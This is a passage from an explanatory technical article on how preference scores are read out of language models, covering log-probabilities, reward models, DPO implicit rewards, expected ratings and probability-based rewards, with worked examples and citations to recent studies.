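# Methods for extracting preference scores from instruction-tuned language models

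## What is a preference score, and where does a language model hold one?

A preference score is a number assigned to a piece of text, with higher numbers for better text. Large language models can score text as well as write it. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, to compare models, and to supply the reward in further training. Researchers use the term "judge" for a language model that is prompted to evaluate text but not specially trained to do so. A readout is the rule that turns a judge's output or internal state into a number. The same judge can have several readouts, which can give the same text conflicting scores.

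A preference pair consists of a request, two responses to it, and a label for the response that people prefer. For example, the request might be "Explain in two sentences why the sky is blue". Response R1 correctly attributes the colour to the scattering of sunlight by air. Response R2 is just as fluent but wrongly attributes it to reflection of the ocean, so the label is R1. A scorer assigns each response a single number, called a scalar score, and gets this pair right when R1's score, s1, is larger than R2's score, s2.

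### The next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any stretch of text it computes one number, a logit, for every token that could come next. Logits can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

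The result is the next-token distribution. To generate text, the software draws a token from this distribution (or takes the most probable one), appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Sampling a single token discards most of the information in the distribution. For illustration, suppose the prompt shows R1 and ends with "Is this response good?", and the logit is 3 for "yes", 1 for "no" and negligible for everything else. The softmax then gives "yes" a probability of 0.88. Someone who reads only the text sees "yes", and would most likely see the same word if the probability were 0.60. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats the sampled verdict as a one-bit version of the underlying probability that produces many ties and loses most of the ranking information.

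So the score sits at one position in the text, where the prompt has given the next token a meaning. Finding that position can take some care. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT graded research articles from one to four stars. One reply consisted of five tokens: "Score", a colon, a space, "3", and an asterisk with line breaks, so the grade was the fourth token. The software also returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. Exponentiating and rescaling the log-probabilities at the fourth position gives a probability for each grade. If four stars has a probability of 0.6 and three and two stars have 0.2 each, the average grade is 3.4, while the most probable grade is 4.

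The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the request and the tokens before it. Products of dozens of numbers below 1 are tiny, so in practice people add log-probabilities instead.

### What instruction tuning adds

A base model has learned only to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if writing a list of quiz questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this kind of failure to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks.

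Instruction tuning continues training on examples of requests paired with good responses. The loss is still next-token prediction, but it is usually computed only on the response tokens. A chat template wraps every message in special markers that identify the speaker, and the last marker opens the assistant's turn. The next-token distribution after that marker covers the possible first tokens of the answer.

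Instruction tuning makes prompted scoring convenient because, after a yes/no question, most of the probability should go to "yes" and "no" rather than to a further question. It is not strictly necessary, though. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human harmlessness labels with labels from a model, typically used a model that had only been pretrained for the labelling and presented the comparison as a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B).

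### How a reward model learns scores from choices

People who label preference pairs supply choices, not numbers. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams:

P(R1 beats R2) = sigmoid(s1 − s2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. With the illustrative scores s1 = 2.0 and s2 = 0.5, R1 wins with probability 0.82. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, so a score of 2.0 on its own has no meaning. (The softmax over "yes" and "no" above is the same formula, with two logits in place of two scores.)

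A trained reward model is a language model that outputs s directly. As Lambert describes the standard design, a small linear layer takes the model's internal vector at the last token of the response and maps it to one number. Training runs through preference pairs and minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(s of the chosen response − s of the rejected response)

With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if the labeler chose R1 and 1.70 if the labeler chose R2. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and by more when the scores were in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

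Ouyang and colleagues trained the best-known early reward model, for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labelers ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, over a dataset of 33,000 prompts. In a cross-validation test, the reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers they had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. These figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with each other. Any report of a judge's accuracy on human preferences should also give this agreement rate as a ceiling.

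A single number per response also forces all responses into one ranking. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes preferences that run in a circle, with apple preferred to banana, banana to cherry, and cherry to apple. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, and the paper's Bradley–Terry reward model did about as well as guessing on data with such cycles. The problem cannot arise with only two responses, as in the sky example.

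### Six ways to get a number

A reward model has a layer trained to output a preference score. An ordinary instruction-tuned model has no such layer, so researchers must get the score from its next-token distribution or from a probe, a small classifier they train on the model's internal activations. The result they get from the distribution depends on the question they put to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical prompts for a model acting as a judge, including one for rating a single response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and another for choosing the better of two responses.

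The numbers in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Readout | What the model gets | What comes back | R1 / R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response log-probability | The request, then the response; no question | Sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, never above 0 | −38 / −35 |
| Yes-probability | One response and "Is this response good?" | Probability of "yes" against "no", from 0 to 1 | 0.88 / 0.31 |
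| Written rating | One response and "Rate it from 1 to 10" | The number in the judge's answer | 8 / 8 |
| Expected rating | The same prompt | Average of the possible ratings, weighted by probability | 8.2 / 7.4 |
| Pairwise judging | Both responses and "Which is better, A or B?" | A choice, or the probability of each option | 0.80 for R1 |
| Trained reward model | The request and the response; no question | An unbounded score | 2.0 / 0.5 |

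In this made-up example, the model assigns R2 a higher log-probability, since a common mistake can be more probable text than the correct explanation. Both responses get the same written rating, although the underlying probability distributions differ.

All of these readouts existed before 2025. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) scored a summary or translation by its probability under a pretrained model, given the source or a reference text. PRISM had earlier taken a similar approach. BARTScore beat the best existing metrics in 16 of 22 test settings. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) kept the sum of log-probabilities but added a description of the task and the desired quality, such as fluency, to the prompt. *Constitutional AI* had already computed preferences from the log-probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang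 and colleagues, 2023) then studied judges that write out their verdicts, either by comparing two answers ("pairwise comparison") or by grading one ("single answer grading"). GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Pairwise comparison becomes impractical with many candidates because the number of pairs grows with the square of their number, while single answer grading can miss small differences.

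### Order, size or probability

How good a score has to be depends on what happens to it next.

In best-of-n, a system samples n responses to one request and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of scores within that request matters, so a judge that grades everything three points too high still picks the same winner. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates of true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that ranks the best one first obtains 0.90, while one that gives all four the same top mark leaves the choice to chance and obtains about 0.74 on average.

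A training reward also needs the gaps between scores to be the right size. Reinforcement learning pushes a model harder toward a response the further its reward exceeds that of the alternatives, so exaggerated gaps misdirect training even when the responses are ranked correctly. The overall scale of the rewards matters too. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its starting version. Under such a penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight.

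Evaluation usually compares models by their average scores over many requests. This requires a 7 for an explanation of the sky to mean about the same as a 7 for tax advice. Best-of-n doesn't require this, because it only compares responses to the same request.

Sometimes the score must be accurate as a probability. A developer might send every comparison below 0.9 to a human reviewer, or train on the probabilities themselves. *Constitutional AI* used the normalised probabilities of its two options as training targets because they were expected to be fairly well calibrated, meaning that they would match observed frequencies. Doubling the illustrative reward scores leaves R1 the winner but widens the gap from 1.5 to 3, which raises the implied probability from 0.82 to 0.95. At most one of those probabilities can be right, so scores that rank two responses correctly can still give the wrong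 probability.

### Accuracy and rank correlation

The simplest test of a scorer is its accuracy on preference pairs, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, use the common rule of giving 1 point for the right winner, 0 for the wrong winner and 0.5 for a tie, which is the average for picking a winner at random. In the table above, the response log-probability gets 0 points, the written rating 0.5, and each of the other readouts 1.

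Leaving out ties overstates the accuracy of a judge that uses few distinct scores. Landesberg had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 distinct values, and about 67% of pairs tied. On the untied pairs, it agreed with the reference labels 67.6% of the time. When ties counted as half credit, agreement fell to 55.2%, not far above chance. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which also counts ties as one half, reports a judge whose scores clustered at 0 and 9, so half of the pairs it compared tied.

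Wang and colleagues point out that pair accuracy favours naming a winner as soon as confidence passes 50%, so a scorer gains nothing by getting its confidence right. A squared-error measure does reward accurate confidence.

For longer lists, researchers use rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order as the reference minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of raw values. *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses it to compare judges' rankings with human scores. If a judge ranks four responses correctly except for swapping the middle two, tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 and Spearman's correlation is 0.80. This basic form of tau equals twice the pair accuracy minus one when ties get half credit,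 so it adds no information to that accuracy.

The choice of correlation coefficient matters less than the choice of what to pool. Fu and colleagues distinguish between computing a correlation for each source text and averaging the results, and computing one correlation over the whole dataset. The pooled correlation can be high merely because some requests get poor answers from every model and the judge gives all of those answers low scores. Landesberg found a pooled correlation of 0.47 between judge and reference, but only 0.27 within prompts. When that judge was used to pick the best of four responses, it achieved 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

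Even a good accuracy figure is weak evidence that a score will work as a training reward. Accuracy measures whether the scores put a fixed set of responses in the right order, while training depends on how far apart the scores are and on responses that the model writes as it changes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with scores from 55.5 to 68.5 on its accuracy-based benchmark. The language models trained against them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, all finished between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with poorer results after training.

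## Can the probability of a response serve as its score?

The probability of a response is, on its own, a poor measure of quality because it is higher for common wording and depends heavily on length. Researchers have obtained more useful scores by comparing it with a second probability, which cancels some of these effects, or by measuring the probability of a known correct answer instead.

GPTScore, from 2023, is the best-known score of the plain kind. Fu and colleagues define it as follows, where T is the prompt, including the source text:

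GPTScore = sum over t of w_t × log p(token t | T, earlier tokens)

Here w_t is the weight of the token at position t, and in their experiments all tokens have the same weight. To score a summary for fluency, they use the instruction "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text". Changing the instruction gives a score for another quality without further training. The model doesn't have to generate any text, because one pass over the finished response gives all the log-probabilities.

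The method assumes that a model instructed to write good text gives good text a high probability, which is only partly true. R2, a common mistake, scores higher than R1 in the illustrative table. Asking for correctness in the prompt may narrow that gap without closing it. The thousands of good ways to explain scattering also split the probability between them, so each gets a small share, while a stock phrase has few variants, so its probability stays concentrated. A precise but rare word also lowers the score, because a token with a probability of 0.01 takes 4.6 off the sum, however apt it is.

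Tuning a model on human feedback doesn't necessarily make its response probabilities better scores. Fu and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and the one tuned on human feedback did worse in most settings. They left the cause open, but such tuning may concentrate probability on the phrasing the model usually produces and leave little for other good phrasings.

### Sum or mean?

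Each extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities or leaves it unchanged. Suppose one response has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and another has 60 tokens with an average of −0.6. The short response scores higher by the sum (−20 against −36), but the long one scores higher by the mean. In the formula above, setting every weight to 1 gives the sum, and setting every weight to 1 divided by the number of tokens gives the mean.

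Length normalisation, which divides the summed log-probability by the number of tokens, replaces a bias toward short responses with a reward for predictable padding. If the 20-token response gains a stock closing remark of 20 tokens averaging −0.2, its sum drops to −24 but its mean rises to −0.6. The response now ties with the 60-token one on the mean, although the remark adds nothing to the explanation. Neither rule is right in general, and the choice between them matters unless the responses are about equally long.

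### Subtracting a second log-probability

Some text is probable after almost any request. One remedy is to subtract the log-probability that the response has without the request:

score = log p(response | request) − log p(response)

The difference measures how much the request raises the probability of the response. These numbers are again invented:

| Response | With the request | Without it | Difference |
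|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (scattering) | −38 | −60 | 22 |
| R2 (ocean) | −35 | −58 | 23 |
| "There are many reasons for this." | −12 | −14 | 2 |

The empty reply has the highest log-probability and the lowest difference, so the subtraction corrects for generic text. It does not correct for R2, because people often give the ocean explanation in answer to this particular question, and the subtraction leaves that association in place.

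A contrast between two prompts is aimed more directly at quality. The same response is scored once after an instruction to write a good answer and once after an instruction to write a bad one:

score = log p(response | request, "good") − log p(response | request, "bad")

If R1 has a log-probability of −36 under the "good" prompt and −40 under the other prompt, its score is the difference, 4. If R2 has −35 and −34, its score is −1, so it ranks below R1 even though it is more likely under the "good" prompt. If both prompts were equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the sigmoid of the score is the probability that the response came from the "good" prompt.

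The score depends heavily on what the model would write when told to answer badly. If its bad answers are mostly rude or garbled, a polite and fluent mistake such as R2 will score like a good answer. Length is also still a problem, because small differences per token add up over a long response and push the sigmoid close to 0 or 1.

### The implicit reward in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It also yields a score that compares the trained model (the policy, π) with the model it started from (the reference, π_ref).

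The derivation starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a high reward r minus the penalty for drift described earlier. For a request x, the policy maximises the average, over the responses y that it writes, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets how much drift costs. Now define a new distribution that reweights the reference by the reward:

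π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

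Nobody can compute Z(x), because it runs over every possible response. But it depends only on the request, so it cancels when two responses to the same request are compared:

r(x, R1) − r(x, R2) = β log( π*(R1|x) / π_ref(R1|x) ) − β log( π*(R2|x) / π_ref(R2|x) )

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference in reward. DPO substitutes the difference into the loss used to train a reward model, replaces π* with the policy π being trained, and optimizes π directly. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward.

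Suppose β is 0.5, and training raises R1's log-probability from −38 to −36 and leaves R2's at −35. R1 then has an implicit reward of 1.0 and R2 has 0, which gives R1 a 73% chance of being preferred to R2. R1 scores higher even though R2 is still more probable, because the score depends on the change in log-probability since training began. Implicit rewards for different requests are not directly comparable because they leave out Z(x).

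Subtracting the reference model's log probability does not remove the effect of length. *LaSeR* (2025) sampled 32 solutions to one competition problem from a reasoning model and tracked the log ratio between that model and its base model. In all 32, the total grew with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher scores. Wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than correct ones, so the bias favours wrong solutions. This evidence comes from a single problem, and the effect may differ in ordinary chat. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method, DICE, that adds a length penalty to the implicit reward to counter the length bias.

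### How well do implicit rewards generalise?

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit reward consistently did worse than a separately trained reward model, in tests on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause by training both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The explicit reward model had the usual linear layer on top. The table gives the average accuracy of each kind.

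| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

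The implicit reward does badly when the wording changes but the meaning stays similar. When the subject changes, it does about as well as the explicit model or better, so the 2024 finding does not hold in every case.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of wording. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time, far below chance. Training had therefore moved the implicit models' scores for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

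Their analysis of the training steps explains how this can happen. An explicit reward model scores the internal vector for the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so raising the score of one raises the scores of the others. An implicit reward can rise only if particular tokens become more probable, and the probabilities of all possible tokens at a position add up to 1. Training that makes "scattering" more likely can therefore make "deflection" less likely at the same point in the sentence, even when either word would work equally well.

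Others had suggested a different explanation, that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, and writing is harder. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit each point of a network exactly once. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet it never generated a correct route. A response's probability can be much higher than it was under the reference model and still be very low, so a model can recognise good answers without being able to write them.

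### Is there a reward in the logits already?

DPO needs preference data, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model already contains an "endogenous reward" from ordinary next-token training alone.

Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour. They treat each token as an action and the training text as the work of an expert. One standard method then looks for a function Q that gives the value of choosing a token, including what can follow it. The objective for finding Q turns out to be the same maximum-likelihood objective that language models are trained on, so the logits are a solution. From Q they recover a reward for each token:

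reward(token) = α log p(token) + V(text so far) − V(text including the token)

V is the value of a piece of unfinished text, computed from the logits that follow it, and α is a scaling constant. Over a whole response, each V is added once and subtracted once, except the first:

reward(response) = α log p(response | request) + V(request)

The last term is the same for every response to a request, so the endogenous reward ranks R1 and R2 by their log-probabilities alone, and R2 again scores higher. Li and colleagues acknowledge that responses common in the training data get higher rewards. The proof reinterprets the old score but does not make common mistakes less likely.

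The proof's guarantees depend on the quality of the training text. The survey of reward modelling lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the proof's assumptions, and web text that includes the ocean explanation hardly meets that standard. The guarantee about preferences is also loose. Li and colleagues bound the gap between the true and inferred preference probabilities by αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With α = 1 and 100 tokens, that requires ε to be under 0.02. The identity behind the proof holds for any training text, logical or not, although *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on it, describes the recovered reward as capturing the logical consistency of the data.

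The experimental results look better than this suggests. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the endogenous reward picked the better response in 70.2% of cases on a reward-model benchmark, compared with 64.6% for a yes/no prompt to the same model and 70.1% for the best of the trained reward models tested. However, the proof uses a plain sum over tokens, while Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight in these tests, multiplying the weight by 0.93 at each token down to a floor of 0.03. On another benchmark they used 0.95 with no floor, which gave the 60th token about 5% of the first token's weight.

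With such weights, the V terms no longer cancel. Next-token training does not determine their values, because adding a constant to all the logits at one position changes V there but leaves every probability the same. The results therefore support a score based mainly on the opening of a response, with settings that varied by benchmark. They are not good evidence for using the response's log-probability itself as a score.

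Like GPTScore, the score depends on the instructions. On pairs of answers labelled for academic readers, it agreed with the labels 76.9% of the time with an academic system prompt and 32.0% with a literary one. The score also worked as a training reward. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from a frozen copy of itself raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. In the example Li and colleagues print, the original model drifts into Python code and invented output, while the trained model solves the problem concisely. Some of the gain may therefore come from less rambling rather than better judgement of mathematics.

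Li and colleagues show that a second round of this training would add nothing, because the new model is already optimal for its own reward. They also warn that a model could assign high reward to its own false statements if they fit its learned patterns, and suggest occasional corrections from people or rules.

### Scoring a reference answer instead

If a correct answer is available, its probability can be a more useful score than the probability of the response. The model first writes out its reasoning and a final answer. The software then replaces that final answer with the correct one and measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer's tokens. Reasoning that leads toward the correct answer makes those tokens more probable, so their probability serves as a score for the reasoning, used mainly as a training reward.

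The VeriFree method's reward is the probability that the model would produce the whole reference answer exactly. On average, this gives the same reward as sampling an answer and checking for an exact match. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that, when only one answer string is correct, VeriFree's variance is never higher than that of sampling and checking.

Multiplying probabilities makes this reward very sensitive to single tokens. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five, but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. They use the mean, and subtract the mean that the reference answer gets with no reasoning at all:

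reward = mean probability with the reasoning − mean probability without it, limited to the range 0 to 1

The subtraction removes credit for answers that were easy to guess from the question. It resembles the subtraction of the unconditional probability above, except that the probability subtracted here is conditioned on the request without the reasoning.

To test the reward, Yu and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each of 100 prompts as correct or incorrect. They then measured how often each method ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, where guessing would score 0.5. On general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a model trained to verify answers scored 0.69. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, reports that the probability reward scored about 0.90. On mathematics, the rule-based checker already scored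 0.95, which left little room for improvement.

RLPR also did well in training. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 53.6 over seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 52.6 for rule-based rewards, 52.0 for the trained verifier and 49.4 for VeriFree. Replacing the mean with the product cut the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4 to 33.5. Leaving out the subtraction lowered performance by 2.7 points. *Residual Advantage* (2026) likewise got better results from plain probabilities than from logarithms in a related setting, where a teacher model guides a student token by token. Rewarding the difference between the two models' probabilities beat the best log-ratio reward by 1.2 points.

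*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about logarithms. It compared the product, the mean probability and the log-probability of the reference answer as rewards for two 3-billion-parameter models. On short mathematical answers, the three rewards performed similarly. When the most probable token was chosen at each step, Llama solved 44.2% of the problems in the MATH benchmark with the product, 44.0% with the mean probability and 43.3% with the log-probability, compared with 42.7% with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. When answers were sampled at random, the log-probability reward did worse, at 34.7% compared with 41.4% for the product.

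The rewards differ more clearly on long answers. A 60-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.6 per token has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the product of its token probabilities provides almost no training signal. On mathematical proofs, training with the product did not change the model's ability to predict the reference proof, while the log-probability and the mean probability both improved it. Answer length probably explains why the product failed in RLPR's test but not on MATH. VeriFree itself excludes reference answers longer than seven tokens.

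As results on proofs improved, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9. The results only matched those of supervised fine-tuning on the proofs without reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter reasoning went with a higher log-probability from the start, which would push training toward shorter reasoning. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. The researchers also note that a related method, JEPO, eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers, after roughly ten times as much training.

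Gupta and Joshi report that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference, and that adding equivalent reference answers helped VeriFree only slightly. They also found that the same method's results vary between papers, depending on how the final answers are graded. All these rewards need a reference answer, which doesn't exist for many of the things people have preferences about, such as tone or tact.

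## What happens when the model is asked for a rating?

The judge model reads one response to a request and returns a number, without needing a reference answer or a second response for comparison. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which instructs the judge to assess correctness, completeness and quality and to return only a single number between a stated minimum and maximum. Any model can supply a written rating, but the rating can change from one run to the next, and a good response often gets the same number as a mediocre one. The probabilities the model assigns to the possible ratings contain more information, and averaging the ratings weighted by those probabilities puts many of the tied responses in the right order.

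### How much do written ratings vary?

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, took 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and had 12 judges rate the responses. Nine of the judges were general instruction-tuned models, and the other three were models trained specifically to evaluate text. The judges used a scale from 1 to 5 and another from 1 to 10, and gave each response ten ratings at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature of 0 in effect always picks the top one.)

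For each response, Girrbach and colleagues counted how many of the ten ratings matched the most frequent one. For the most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, 70–80% of the ratings matched. For Prometheus-v2 7B and Llama 8B, only 40–50% did.

These figures are worse than they look, because a judge that picked 7 or 8 at random with equal probability would score about 62% on this measure. In ten ratings, one of the two numbers usually comes up more than five times. The weakest judges scored below 62%, so they must have spread their ratings for many responses over three or more values.

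Always taking the most probable token would make the ratings repeatable, but it would also hide this uncertainty.

### Why do so many responses tie?

The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On the 1–10 scale, chosen responses often averaged above 8, and rejected ones averaged only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges give high ratings because most responses look strong in isolation.

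The judge can only write whole numbers, so if nearly all of them are 7, 8 or 9, it is in effect using a three-point scale. Compressing the scores into a narrow range would not spoil the ranking if fractional scores were allowed, because 7.9 would still rank above 7.6.

Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4's preferences in two ways. Strict agreement counts only the pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher rating, while lenient agreement also counts ties. The difference between strict and lenient agreement is the share of ties, and their average is the accuracy with half credit for ties. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

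| Judge | Scale | Strict | Lenient | Ties | Half-credit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 92.6% | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 88.3% | 27.1% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 87.5% | 51.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 83.1% | 44.2% | 61.0% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 85.9% | 69.0% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 68.1% | 33.8% | 51.2% |

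Increasing the rating scale from 5 levels to 10 to reduce ties helped little. InternLM2.5 tied half as often on the longer scale, but the share of pairs it put in the wrong order rose from 14% to 32%, so its accuracy stayed close to chance. Across all 12 judges, most of the ties that the longer scale removed became guesses, and half-credit accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +3.4 points.

### The expected rating

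The expected rating uses the same prompt but averages over the next-token distribution, as in the earlier example of research articles graded in stars. The software finds the position of the rating, looks up the probability p(k) of each allowed number k there, and calculates

expected rating = sum of k × p(k) / sum of p(k)

Dividing by the sum of p(k) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

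Suppose the judge rates the two explanations of the blue sky from 1 to 10 and produces these illustrative probabilities:

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (scattering) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 8 | 8.25 |
| R2 (ocean) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 | 8 | 7.40 |

At a temperature of 0, the judge writes the mode, which is the most probable rating. The mode is 8 for both responses, so the written ratings tie. The mean is 7 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.55 + 9 × 0.35 = 8.25 for R1 and 6 × 0.15 + 7 × 0.30 + 8 × 0.55 = 7.40 for R2. The means differ because the remaining probability is mostly on 9 for R1 and entirely on 6 and 7 for R2.

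Sampling one rating for each response at a temperature of 1 would recover some of this difference, but with a lot of noise. R1 would get the higher rating 61% of the time, R2 would get it 6% of the time, and the two would tie 33% of the time.

*TrustJudge* (2025) proves that the mean can separate responses that the mode cannot, by constructing two distributions with the same mode and different means. Experiments are needed to test whether the mean also ranks those responses correctly. According to the paper, taking the mode loses information, and this loss is a primary source of inconsistency in judges' scores.

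The best-known early use of the expected rating is *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a method for evaluating generated text with GPT-4. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the model first writes a list of steps for evaluating a quality such as coherence, then rates the text from 1 to 5 with those steps in the prompt. The software averages the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. By 2026 this average had become a routine choice. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), for example, uses it as a judge's ordinary score before correcting for bias.

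### Finding the right token

With an open model, the software can write the start of the reply itself, such as "Rating:", so that the next token should be the number. Wang and colleagues did this for judges that gave a rating without reasoning first. When a prompt specified an output format, they used it to locate the rating. Otherwise they took the last position at which the allowed ratings had a total probability above 0.5. If no position qualified, the response got the minimum score of 1. A formatting failure then gets the same score as a terrible response, so it helps to count these failures.

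Longer replies contain numbers besides the rating, such as "Step 2" or "5 charts". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies judges that handle images as well as text, first looks for a digit after "Score:", then for one near the word "score" or "rating", and finally takes the last valid digit in the reply. A manual check of 300 outputs found no errors. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, also matters because some tokenizers treat "8" with a space before it as a different token from "8" alone.

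Commercial services usually return only the most probable tokens at each position. *Auditing the Judge* worked with a limit of 20. If an allowed rating is missing from the list, researchers have to assign it a probability. The ChatGPT study of research quality described earlier used zero, while *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* used 0.00001. On a five-point scale, this choice changes the average by less than 0.001. It matters more on long scales, where the missing ratings can have a substantial total probability.

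Skipping the rescaling can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge assigns 15% of its probability for R1 to words such as "The", and the numbers share the other 85% in the same proportions as before. Without rescaling, R1's score falls from 8.25 to 7.01, below R2's 7.40, for a reason unrelated to how well R1 explains the sky. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) uses a rule that can cause this problem. The rule goes through the tokens from most to least probable, stops at the first one that isn't a number, and adds up each number times its probability without rescaling. It therefore also drops any ratings less probable than that token.

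### Ratings that take several tokens

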